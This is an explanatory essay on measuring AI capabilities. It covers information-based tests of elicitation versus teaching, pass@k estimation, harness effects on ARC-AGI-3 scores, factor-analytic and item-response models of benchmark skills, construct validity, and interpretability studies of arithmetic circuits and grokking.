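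A hundred numbers are unlikely to hold everything a model needs for a broad skill, so this is good evidence, though not proof, that the original models already contained most of it. A parameter stored in 32 bits could in principle hold 32 bits of information, so 100 of them could hold 3,200. The full multiplication table for single digits takes only 700 bits, at seven bits per product. According to Donoway and colleagues, real training stores far less than 32 bits per parameter, but a small number of parameters could still in principle supply a small skill from nothing.

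Donoway and colleagues therefore measure the information itself. Each time the model meets a new training example, they record its loss on the correct answer just before it trains on that example. They add up these losses and subtract what the final model would lose on the same number of fresh examples. They call the result the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

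Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average loss on examples it has not seen. The loss is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2, so a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits.

Two models might both start with a loss of 3 bits per example and end at 0.5. The first drops to 0.5 after a single example, so its EDL is 2.5 bits. The second stays at 3 bits for 1,000 examples before it drops, so its EDL is 2,500 bits. Their losses before and after training are the same, but the second model needed a thousand times as much information from the examples. If the training answers are random, a model may memorise them, but this won't help it with new examples, and the EDL stays near zero. EDL therefore measures what the model learned about the task rather than how much effort the training took.

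Donoway and colleagues preview results from a companion study of Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. When training elicited a capability, the information gained per token fell steadily as the training set grew, but when training taught a new one, it rose at first. In one experiment, the researchers taught models to multiply using operator notation, then measured how they learned a related task. Learning that task now looked like elicitation instead of teaching, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is the most convincing of these results because the researchers had taught the models the first skill themselves, so they knew it was there.

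*Bits That Count* reports that a few bits of information from a single example can often unlock a large share of a model's maximum performance, while teaching a model to reach a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more. Its tests included reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions.

The companion study also found limits on how much a small set of trainable parameters can absorb. Such a set fell behind full fine-tuning when the task required more than about one bit per parameter in teaching, or more than between 0.01 and 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation. It is not known why the limits lie there.

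There are several reasons not to treat a number of bits as a strict line between revealing a skill and supplying it. Learning the six-digit access code takes only about 20 bits, even though the model had no trace of it before. EDL also averages over the whole test distribution, so fine-tuning could teach a rare and dangerous skill and still have a low EDL. For example, a new skill that matters for one question in a hundred and saves one bit on each of those adds only 0.01 bits per example. Learning an answer format, such as starting every reply with "The answer is", can also obscure the pattern, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. A training procedure that takes longer to reach the same final loss will also give a higher EDL for the same starting model.

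Even so, a broad improvement from a few bits of information is strong evidence that the model already had the skill, because a few bits can't encode a procedure like long multiplication. A high EDL is weaker evidence that the model lacked the skill, since the training may just have been inefficient. Between these extremes, it seems better to report how much information the training supplied than to argue about whether it revealed or created the skill.

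### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model writes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Researchers dispute whether this creates reasoning skills or makes existing ones more reliable. One argument for the second view is that the method can reward a solution only if the model has already produced it. EDL doesn't settle the dispute in its present form, because Donoway and colleagues analyse only training on examples that come with the correct answer.

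Much of the argument turns on a metric called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on a problem is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On one of the programming problems that Chen and colleagues show, Codex has a 0.5% chance of success in a single attempt, but about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

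Testers don't know p and have to estimate it. Making exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy result, so Chen and colleagues made n = 200 attempts, counted the number c that were correct, and computed

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts chosen at random are all wrong. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and one is right. Six of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula gives 0.36. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate is biased, while theirs is right on average.

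Which of two models scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed at each problem. For example, a model might have a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. After reinforcement learning, it might have a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. The trained model would score higher with one attempt per problem, but the original would score higher with many.

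| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model does far better than the original when each gets one attempt at a problem, but the original solves more problems when each gets 18 or more. Someone who thinks reinforcement learning only sharpens existing skills would say that the original model could already solve everything the trained one can, and that training made it more reliable on some problems and less likely to solve others.

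A crossover like this is weaker evidence than it looks, because at large k a model can succeed by luck. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 99, a model that guesses at random will solve about 63% of the problems within 100 attempts without any reasoning. Luck is less of a problem in programming tests, where code has to pass several checks, than in maths problems, where faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct final answer.

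The comparison also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for 100, because a higher temperature produces more varied attempts. If reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts more alike, part of that model's disadvantage over many attempts might disappear at a higher temperature. A fair comparison would use the best temperature for each model and each number of attempts.

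New combinations of old skills are also hard to classify. A model may be able to add and to follow a sequence of steps, yet never combine these into long multiplication. If reinforcement learning gets it to do so, the model already had the steps but not the method. Or suppose that a problem takes 20 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so it will almost certainly fail when measured by pass@100. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time. The training created a capability if we judge by pass@100, but made an existing one more reliable if we judge by the separate steps or by pass@k with k in the millions.

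Part of the disagreement is therefore about how many attempts (k) to allow. If having a capability requires reliable success, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts doesn't have it, and training that makes the model reliable has supplied it, regardless of what the training built on. A large k is better for capabilities such as writing malware, where someone can easily check every attempt.

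Without a checker, most of the benefit of repeated attempts disappears. Codex-S, a further fine-tuned version of Codex, solved 37.7% of the test problems in one attempt, and at least one of 100 attempts was correct for 77.5% of them. Choosing the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token from the 100, without running the tests, solved 44.5%. The 77.5% therefore measures Codex-S together with a program that recognises a correct answer.

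### Where the model ends

A checker, a code tool or a memory can raise a score as much as a better prompt does, so anyone claiming a capability also has to specify what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin propose treating a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed in all evaluations of that model, and treating whatever testers vary as background conditions. They count the tokenizer and the sampling method as background because researchers sometimes change both. If the surrounding software becomes complex enough, for example by chaining many calls to a language model, they would treat the whole system as a new model.

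A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the harness used to test it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. It measures both whether the player finishes and how efficiently it uses its actions. For a September 2026 test, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both published on the same day.

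The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, but nothing else of its earlier reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is better to compare the harnesses at the same setting:

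| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting hardly affects Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter but affects them a great deal with the Standard harness, although Astra did worse there with low effort than with none. The higher scores with the Provider Adapter didn't come from spending more, since at maximum effort that run cost about $17,300, compared with about $26,100 for the Standard run. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses at the same setting, it used 49% fewer tokens in total with the Provider Adapter.

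Under Harding and Sharadin's rule, the harness is a background condition because ARC Prize varied it, so both scores belong to the same model. But the model's boundary then depends on what testers happen to do. If everyone had used only the Standard harness, it would have counted as part of Astra until somebody tried another one. For a customer whose software always preserves the hidden reasoning, that feature is fixed and the model effectively includes it. The rule works well as a convention within one set of tests, but readers can't use it to determine which of the two scores is Astra's real one.

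The Provider Adapter gives Astra no information about the games. It preserves material that Astra produced, which the Standard harness would have dropped unless Astra had copied it into its notes. The difference between the scores is therefore much more like the effect of "work step by step", which reveals a skill, than like that of a prompt that supplies the method. We can reasonably conclude that Astra can solve these games when it keeps its earlier reasoning, and that it does much worse when it must rely on its notes.

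ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols' movements. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The Standard harness also differs from the human test, since it gives the model a place for notes. But people could remember earlier turns without notes, so giving both the same equipment would not have made the comparison fair.

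The choice of harness also affects comparisons with people and with other models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describing the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The evidence is that Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels in runs with the Provider Adapter. News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The like-for-like increase is therefore still eightfold, but the headlines made it look almost thirteenfold.

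## Finding skills in the pattern of test scores

A benchmark score describes performance only on that benchmark, however carefully the tester fixes the prompt and the harness. A buyer usually wants to know something broader, such as whether a model can do mathematics. Psychologists have the same problem with people, so they give many tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. If models that do well at algebra also tend to do well at geometry, a shared factor may underlie both scores. Some researchers define a skill as this hidden, or latent, factor.

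### Loadings and factors

The basic factor model describes the test scores of one AI model as

x = L f + e

Here x is the list of a model's test scores, f is the list of its factor scores (how much it has of each unobserved quantity), L is a table of loadings, and e is error. A loading measures how strongly a test depends on a factor, and it is the same for every model. The error covers whatever is peculiar to one test, such as a confusing instruction or a mistake in the answer key.

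Suppose there are two factors, arithmetic and language, and a model scores 2 on arithmetic and −1 on language. Its arithmetic score is two standard deviations above the average for the models in the sample, and its language score is one standard deviation below.

| Test | Loading on arithmetic | Loading on language | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Word problems | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
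| Reading comprehension | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.7 |

The prediction for addition is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. If the model's actual score is 1.5, the remaining −0.2 is error.

Researchers know neither the loadings nor the factor scores in advance, so they estimate them from the correlations between tests. If two tests depend on a single factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher chooses the number of factors and estimates every loading. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher first sets some loadings to zero, for instance by assuming that arithmetic skill has no effect on reading scores, and then checks how well the model fits the data.

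In exploratory analysis, different sets of factors can fit the same scores equally well. We could replace the two factors above with a "general" factor (their sum divided by √2) and an "arithmetic rather than language" factor (their difference divided by √2). The model would then score about 0.71 on the first and 2.12 on the second, and addition would have loadings of about 0.71 and 0.57. The predicted addition score would still be 1.7, and all the other predictions would stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether there is one general skill or two separate ones. Researchers usually choose the version in which each test loads heavily on one factor and hardly at all on the others, because it is easier to interpret.

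### The chance of solving one problem

Item response theory applies the same idea to single problems. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give a common version:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In this formula, *θ* is the model's level, *b* is the difficulty of the problem, and *a* sets how sharply the chance of success changes around that difficulty. If *a* is 1, a model at level 2 has a 73% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 1, a 50% chance at difficulty 2 and a 27% chance at difficulty 3. If *a* is 3, the chances are 95%, 50% and 5%. Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing. With five options, a model that guesses at random is right 20% of the time, so the 27% chance in the first example rises to 20% + 80% × 0.27, or about 42%.

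The level θ is more useful than a percentage because it applies to problems outside the test. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares θ to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres. From that we can predict how she will do at any height, whereas we learn little from her clearing 85% of her attempts unless we also know how high the bar was.

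The formula assumes that a higher level always helps. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that this is wrong for propensities, which are tendencies such as risk aversion. One of their questions offers a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a model that is too cautious or too reckless gets the question wrong. The researchers therefore use a hump-shaped curve for propensities, and they predicted performance better with capabilities and propensities together than with either alone. So a pattern in test scores may reflect a tendency rather than a skill.

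### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists call an unobserved quantity such as reasoning a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. The classic evidence for construct validity is that tests of the same construct correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other constructs (discriminant validity).

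*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, illustrates this with MATH and FrontierMath, two sets of math problems. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if both correlate as strongly with a geography quiz as with each other, the scores are evidence only of a general tendency to do well on benchmarks. Discriminant validity is especially hard to show for language models, because larger models do better at almost everything.

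### The first factor studies

Burnell and colleagues made the first attempt in 2023, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. According to Kearns's summary, they analysed 29 language models, with 410 million to 530 billion parameters, on a few dozen tasks from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension explained 33% of the variation that the tasks shared, more than either other factor, and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. The factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards of social science, which the team had expected with so few language models.

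Ilić and Gignac followed in 2024 with a confirmatory analysis of 591 models. They began with categories from research on human cognition, such as quantitative knowledge and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They got one with two factors, one combining reading, writing and specialist knowledge, and another on which every test loaded heavily. They called the second factor "Artificial General Ability", after the general factor in human intelligence research, and it accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

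### Separating skill from size

Kearns suspected that these dominant factors mostly reflected model size. The thesis uses 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for openly available models, and 19 multiple-choice subtasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The subtasks include detecting sarcasm, counting objects and keeping track of objects that people swap.

Kearns changes the standard factor model in two ways. First, each factor score depends partly on the logarithm of the parameter count, with a remainder that can differ between models of the same size. Size therefore affects test scores through the factors. Second, it corrects the scores for guessing and stretches the scale near its ends. On a test with two answer options per question, going from 95% to 99% then counts for almost as much as going from 75% to 95%.

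| Version of the factor model | Share of common variation explained by the largest factors |
|---|---|
| Raw scores, no size term | 72%, 16% |
| Rescaled scores, no size term | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Rescaled scores with size term | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Rescaling the scores, rather than including size, broke up the dominant factor. The middle row has no size term, yet its factors are almost the same as those in the last row. Kearns, however, concludes that including size shows the dominant factor to be an illusion. Two measures of fit that penalise extra complexity favour including size, while the others slightly favour leaving it out.

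Model size explains some, but not all, of the correlation between subtasks. The average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when Kearns removed the effect of parameter count. Some of the remaining correlation may come from other differences in scale, since parameter count doesn't show how long a model trained or on what data. The three factors in the full version also rise with size, which accounts for 38% to 55% of the variation in each.

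Kearns also tested whether the factors help predict results on a new test. For each of the 19 subtasks, Kearns estimated the factors from the other 18 and used the weaker 80% of models to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for a prediction from parameter count alone, and the factors gave the smaller error on every subtask. This is good evidence that scores on other tests contain predictive information beyond model size.

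The evidence that factor analysis outperforms its main alternative, principal component analysis, is much weaker. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis in 2024. It is similar to factor analysis but does not account for errors specific to one test. In Kearns's comparison, principal component analysis had an average error of 1.47, and factor analysis did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask.

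### Recovering profiles that are already known

Nobody knows the true factor scores of a real model, so the estimates can't be checked against them. Prunty and colleagues got around this by inventing test-takers. They wanted to match AI systems to workplace tasks, and started with a list of 18 capabilities, such as planning, semantic memory (general knowledge) and theory of mind. For each capability, they wrote a rubric for rating how much of it a problem requires, from 0 (none) to 5 (a very high level). Two language models then applied the rubrics to 19,535 problems from 22 existing benchmarks. The ratings differed too much for two capabilities, so the team dropped them. The team merged the other 16 into eight broader capabilities, because problems that required one often required several others.

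In this method, a problem's difficulty comes from the ratings, not from how models performed on it. The chance of success depends on how far the model's level is above or below each demand. Suppose a model is 2 above one demand and 2 below another. If strengths make up for weaknesses, the average margin is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. If only the weakest capability counts, the chance is 12%. The team used a compromise that gives about 21%, assuming no other adjustment.

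The researchers invented 20 agents with known profiles, simulated their answers to all the problems, and then estimated the profiles from those answers. The correlation between true and estimated levels averaged 0.84 across the eight capabilities, with a low of 0.76. For each agent's relative strengths and weaknesses, the correlation was 0.92.

Recovering an agent's overall level was harder. The formula contains a constant that shifts all the predictions up or down, so a strong agent with a low constant looks the same as a weak agent with a high one. When the team estimated a separate constant for each agent, the correlation for overall level was 0.12. With one constant for all agents, it rose to 0.98.

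Success on the simulated answers shows that the problems contain enough information to separate the eight capabilities if the formula is right. That was far from certain, because some of the capabilities appear in nearly every problem. As Prunty and colleagues say, this success doesn't establish that real models follow the formula, because the team generated the simulated answers with the same formula it used to analyse them.

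The team then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. On average, semantic memory was their strongest capability, at 5.6, and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of view) was their weakest, at 0.3. This gap needs some caution because the team does not assume that a demand of 4 means the same for one capability as for another. Accuracy on the problems that required these capabilities was also much closer, at 59% and 46%, and 5.6 is higher than the demand of any problem in the battery. Comparisons within one capability are safer. For planning and simulating actions, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's level was 4.25 and the next best system's was 2.37.

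### Three accounts of what makes a test valid

Statistics can show that scores on some tests are correlated, but calling what those tests share "reasoning" needs a further argument. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of what that argument should be.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended a causal account of measurement in 2004. On this account, a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Most people think of thermometers this way, with temperature causing the reading. A correlation between two benchmarks therefore isn't enough to show that they measure reasoning. If the answers to both leaked into the same training data, memorisation could make their scores correlate, although neither would then measure reasoning.

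Freiesleben objects that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave as if it reasons. Research on networks' internal computations has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition.

Samuel Messick proposed the inferential account in 1989, and Michael Kane later refined it into what is often called argument-based validity. On this account, the question is whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. A score on a mathematics benchmark might justify using a model to help with homework but not to file tax returns. The account fits the way buyers and regulators use scores and doesn't require a view about what exists inside the model. Freiesleben objects that it offers little help in saying what reasoning is. He notes that Kane himself thought inferences about theoretical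 constructs typically need the kind of network the third account describes.

The nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955, defines a construct by its relations to other constructs and to observable results. For example, reasoning might be defined as something that people use to continue sequences and solve syllogisms, that tends to accompany a good working memory, and that is independent of emotional intelligence. The account gives researchers testable predictions without requiring reasoning to be a thing inside the model.

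Freiesleben favours this account. He suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognition, which groups narrow tasks under broad capabilities, and broad capabilities under a general factor. Researchers would build and check a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a score for each capability, and see whether the scores correlate as the theory predicts. If they don't, either the benchmarks or the theory could be wrong. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature.

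Freiesleben argues persuasively against relying on the inferential account alone, because we need some idea of what reasoning is to judge whether a score supports the claim that a model reasons. His argument against the causal account is less convincing. Researchers can change a network's internals and rerun the same query, which they can't do with a person, so causal claims may turn out to be easier to test in language models than in people. If the evidence is still fragmentary, that may be a reason to withhold the claim rather than accept a weaker standard. Freiesleben answers that correlations of the right kind are at least a necessary sign of a common cause, and that they partly justify using a word like "reasoning" even if there is no common cause.

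Correlations are also a poor test when nearly all of them are positive. The subtasks in Kearns's data are quite different, yet the correlations between them average 0.64, so reasoning will probably correlate with working memory whatever the benchmarks measure. The prediction that reasoning is independent of emotional intelligence will probably fail for the same reason. A network for language models would have to predict the strength of each correlation, preferably after controlling for scale.

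Starting from a human theory is also risky if researchers follow the advice to suspect the benchmarks first. A language model could really be excellent at reasoning and poor at working memory, even if the theory says otherwise. Researchers who kept revising the tests to fit the theory might make the model look more human than it is. Ilić and Gignac may have failed to fit human categories because language models really do differ from people. Kearns warns against importing whole theories from cognitive science for this reason.

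Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may differ from the human one. He wants to start from human theory because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. This is a good reason to use human theory when deciding what to test, but it doesn't help us decide whether to doubt the theory or the results when the two disagree.

### Listing skills in advance or extracting them from tests

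A network of skills also needs a starting list of skills. The taxonomy in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* takes its 14 domains from textbooks and research on human cognition and arranges them in three layers. Perception, attention and memory are in the lowest layer, language and reasoning in the middle, and planning and moral reasoning at the top. The taxonomy leaves out human skills that don't apply to language models, such as fine motor control, and includes cultural competence because people from many cultures use these models.

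Listing skills in advance can reveal which ones researchers have neglected, whereas factor analysis can't discover a skill that nobody has tested. The team used language models to classify by subject 15,934 papers from four major conferences between 2023 and 2025. Understanding and producing meaning in language was a direct subject of 22.3% of the papers, and reasoning was a direct subject of 21.3%. Six domains, including theory of mind, emotion and moral reasoning, were each a direct subject of fewer than 2%.

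The weakness of such a list is that models' skills may not divide up in the same way. The team says that the way it built the list does not independently validate the dependencies it proposes between domains. The survey of papers can't validate them either. In the survey, 62 papers were directly about both theory of mind and social reasoning, when about two would be expected by chance, but this is evidence of researchers' interests and doesn't show which skills develop together in models.

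*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extracts skills from the test problems. A language model briefly describes the capability each problem requires, and software groups similar descriptions into clusters, then divides those into smaller ones. A language model names each cluster, and the tester can then check a model's accuracy on each one. On the MATH benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

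EvalTree gets its skills from data, but it clusters problems by the similarity of their descriptions, not by test scores. A model that solves one problem in a cluster isn't necessarily more likely to solve the others, so a cluster differs from a factor, and a low score on a cluster doesn't show that the model failed for the same reason on each problem it got wrong.

Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree on simulated results in which they had planted ten known weaknesses, and it generally found them more accurately than two alternatives. They also trained a model on new problems aimed at weaknesses EvalTree had found. This improved accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on the same number of general math problems. The training result is more convincing than the simulation because it shows that the clusters can help improve a real model.

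### Misleading names

Whichever method produces a factor or a cluster, someone has to name it, and the name can suggest more than the evidence supports. Zeng and colleagues found an example in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies. Two small models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on a cluster whose name referred to "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication". Many of the requests in that cluster were toxic, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied over those that refused. The ranking therefore mostly reflected the models' propensity to comply and what the voters wanted, although the name suggests that the small models were better at ethical communication.

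Names for factors can be just as doubtful. In Kearns's full version, the factor that improves earliest as models get larger has its highest loadings on counting objects, reading tables, understanding dates and recommending films. Kearns explains the last as detecting sentiment, but it is hard to think of one skill that covers all four. These may simply be the tasks that smaller models can already do.

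A researcher can test a factor's name by using it to predict, before looking at the scores, which new tests should depend on that factor. Kearns tried something similar with a subtask about identifying shapes from drawing code, which seems to require both parsing and common sense. The subtask loaded on the two factors that Kearns associates with these abilities, but this was one example and the expected link was loose.

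### Different samples, different skills

Factors depend on the models and tests in the sample. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, Ilić and Gignac found one general factor and one mixed one, and Kearns found either one dominant factor or three main ones, depending on the scale of the scores. The studies used different models, tests and methods, so we can't tell which of these caused the results to differ. A sample of models that were all the same size would have no size factor. The share of variation that a factor explains also depends on the tests. A battery with ten arithmetic tests and one reading test will make arithmetic look like the most important skill.

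The number of models can be misleading too. The leaderboard's 4,576 entries used only 64 distinct architectures, and Ilić and Gignac had cut an earlier version from 3,862 models to 591, mainly to remove redundant ones. If hundreds of entries are small variations on the same original, their scores will be alike for reasons unrelated to how skills are organised. Developers may also release only the models that test well.

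Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point to rubrics as a solution. If the difficulty of each problem is set by ratings, a tester can estimate one system's capabilities without comparing it with others. The results then depend much less on the sample of models, but they still depend on it to some extent. Prunty and colleagues could recover an agent's overall level only by using a constant that all the agents shared. They also merged 16 capabilities into eight because certain demands happened to occur together in their problems. Another set of problems might have kept some of those capabilities separate.

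### Differences between models and parts of a model

A factor describes how models differ, not what any one model contains. If every model in a sample adds perfectly, the addition scores don't vary, so the analysis will find no addition factor. A developer with more money can also train larger models on better data, which improves both their arithmetic and their detection of sarcasm. Those two skills would load on the same factor even if every model used separate computations for them.

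A factor that predicts results on new tests still helps a buyer, even if it doesn't correspond to a part of the network. Rubrics also avoid the problem with addition, because they compare one model's results on easier and harder problems and don't need models to differ. But correlations between models can't establish that a model has a reasoning component, or that removing one skill would leave another intact. Kearns makes no causal claim for the factors in the thesis and suggests that researchers test such claims by intervening on the circuits inside a model.

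## Finding skills in a network's internal computations

Anwar and colleagues describe a definition of capability based on a model's internal computations. Under this definition, a model can add if any part of it computes addition, even if that part is inactive during testing. A model that refused every request for a sum could therefore still count as able to add. The idea comes from neuroscience, just as the idea of latent factors comes from psychology.

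### Circuits and how researchers find them

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a series of layers. The layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons, simple units that each output one number. Researchers draw the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a small part of this graph that performs most of the computation for one behaviour.

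To find a circuit, researchers change one component at a time and watch the output. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used a form of this called activation patching to study arithmetic in four openly available language models. They paired a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", which should give 158, with an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", which should give 38. They ran the model on the second prompt and saved every component's output. Then they ran it on the first prompt, replacing one component's output with the saved one. If 158 became less probable or 38 more probable, that component mattered.

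The direction of the swap affects what it tests, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Putting a component's output from the wrong problem into the right one tests whether the component is necessary, while the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. A small effect doesn't prove that a component plays no part, because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

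Nikankin and colleagues then checked the whole circuit by replacing everything outside it with its average output. They measured how much of the model's behaviour survived:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Faithfulness compares a circuit with the full model using a ratio, the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any answer. It is the circuit's gain in this ratio over a baseline, divided by the full model's gain. In the baseline, every component gives its average output. If the ratio is 0.2 in the baseline, 1 with the full model and 0.968 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.768/0.8, or 0.96. The arithmetic circuit in Meta's Llama 3 8B reached 0.96 on average. That isn't the share of problems it got right, because the circuit gets a problem wrong whenever its ratio is below 1.

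### A small network that adds on a circle

The most complete account of addition inside a network comes from a study of a very small transformer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so the right answer for 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

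The network turned out to add by rotation, much as we add hours on a clock face. It works in three steps:

1. It represents each number a as an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, by storing the sine and cosine of the angle.
2. It combines the two inputs using school trigonometry, for example cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

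A single value of k would make near misses hard to rule out. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network therefore used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. This is unusually strong evidence because the trigonometric account predicts which parts the network doesn't need.

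The network got every training sum right early on but failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the final method to define two measures of hidden progress:

- Restricted loss is the loss when the network's output keeps only the five key frequencies. It falls as the trigonometric method improves.
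- Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to depend on them instead of on memorised answers.

| Passes through the data | What changed inside | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training sums | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The trigonometric circuit formed | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded | Fell suddenly |

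The memorised answers faded because the training procedure penalised large parameters, and the trigonometric method needed smaller ones. For thousands of passes, the network contained a growing circuit for modular addition while doing badly on new sums. A definition based on internal computations can count that circuit as a capability, or at least a partial one, before it shows up in ordinary test results. The sudden improvement on new sums also appears in the loss, so it doesn't come merely from scoring answers as right or wrong.

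The two measures would be hard to use as a warning. The researchers needed the finished network to identify which five frequencies to track, and they could not predict when the jump would come. They also said the analysis took a lot of manual work and the measures were specific to small networks on one task.

### Rules of thumb in larger models

Nikankin and colleagues found that general-purpose language models do arithmetic with a loose collection of neurons, which they called a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to explain most of the arithmetic. Many of them responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one raised the scores of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction fell in that range.

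No single rule of this kind gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180 and another does the same for answers ending in 8. Both raise 158, 168 and 178, so a third rule has to separate these. Each rule adds a little to the scores, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total.

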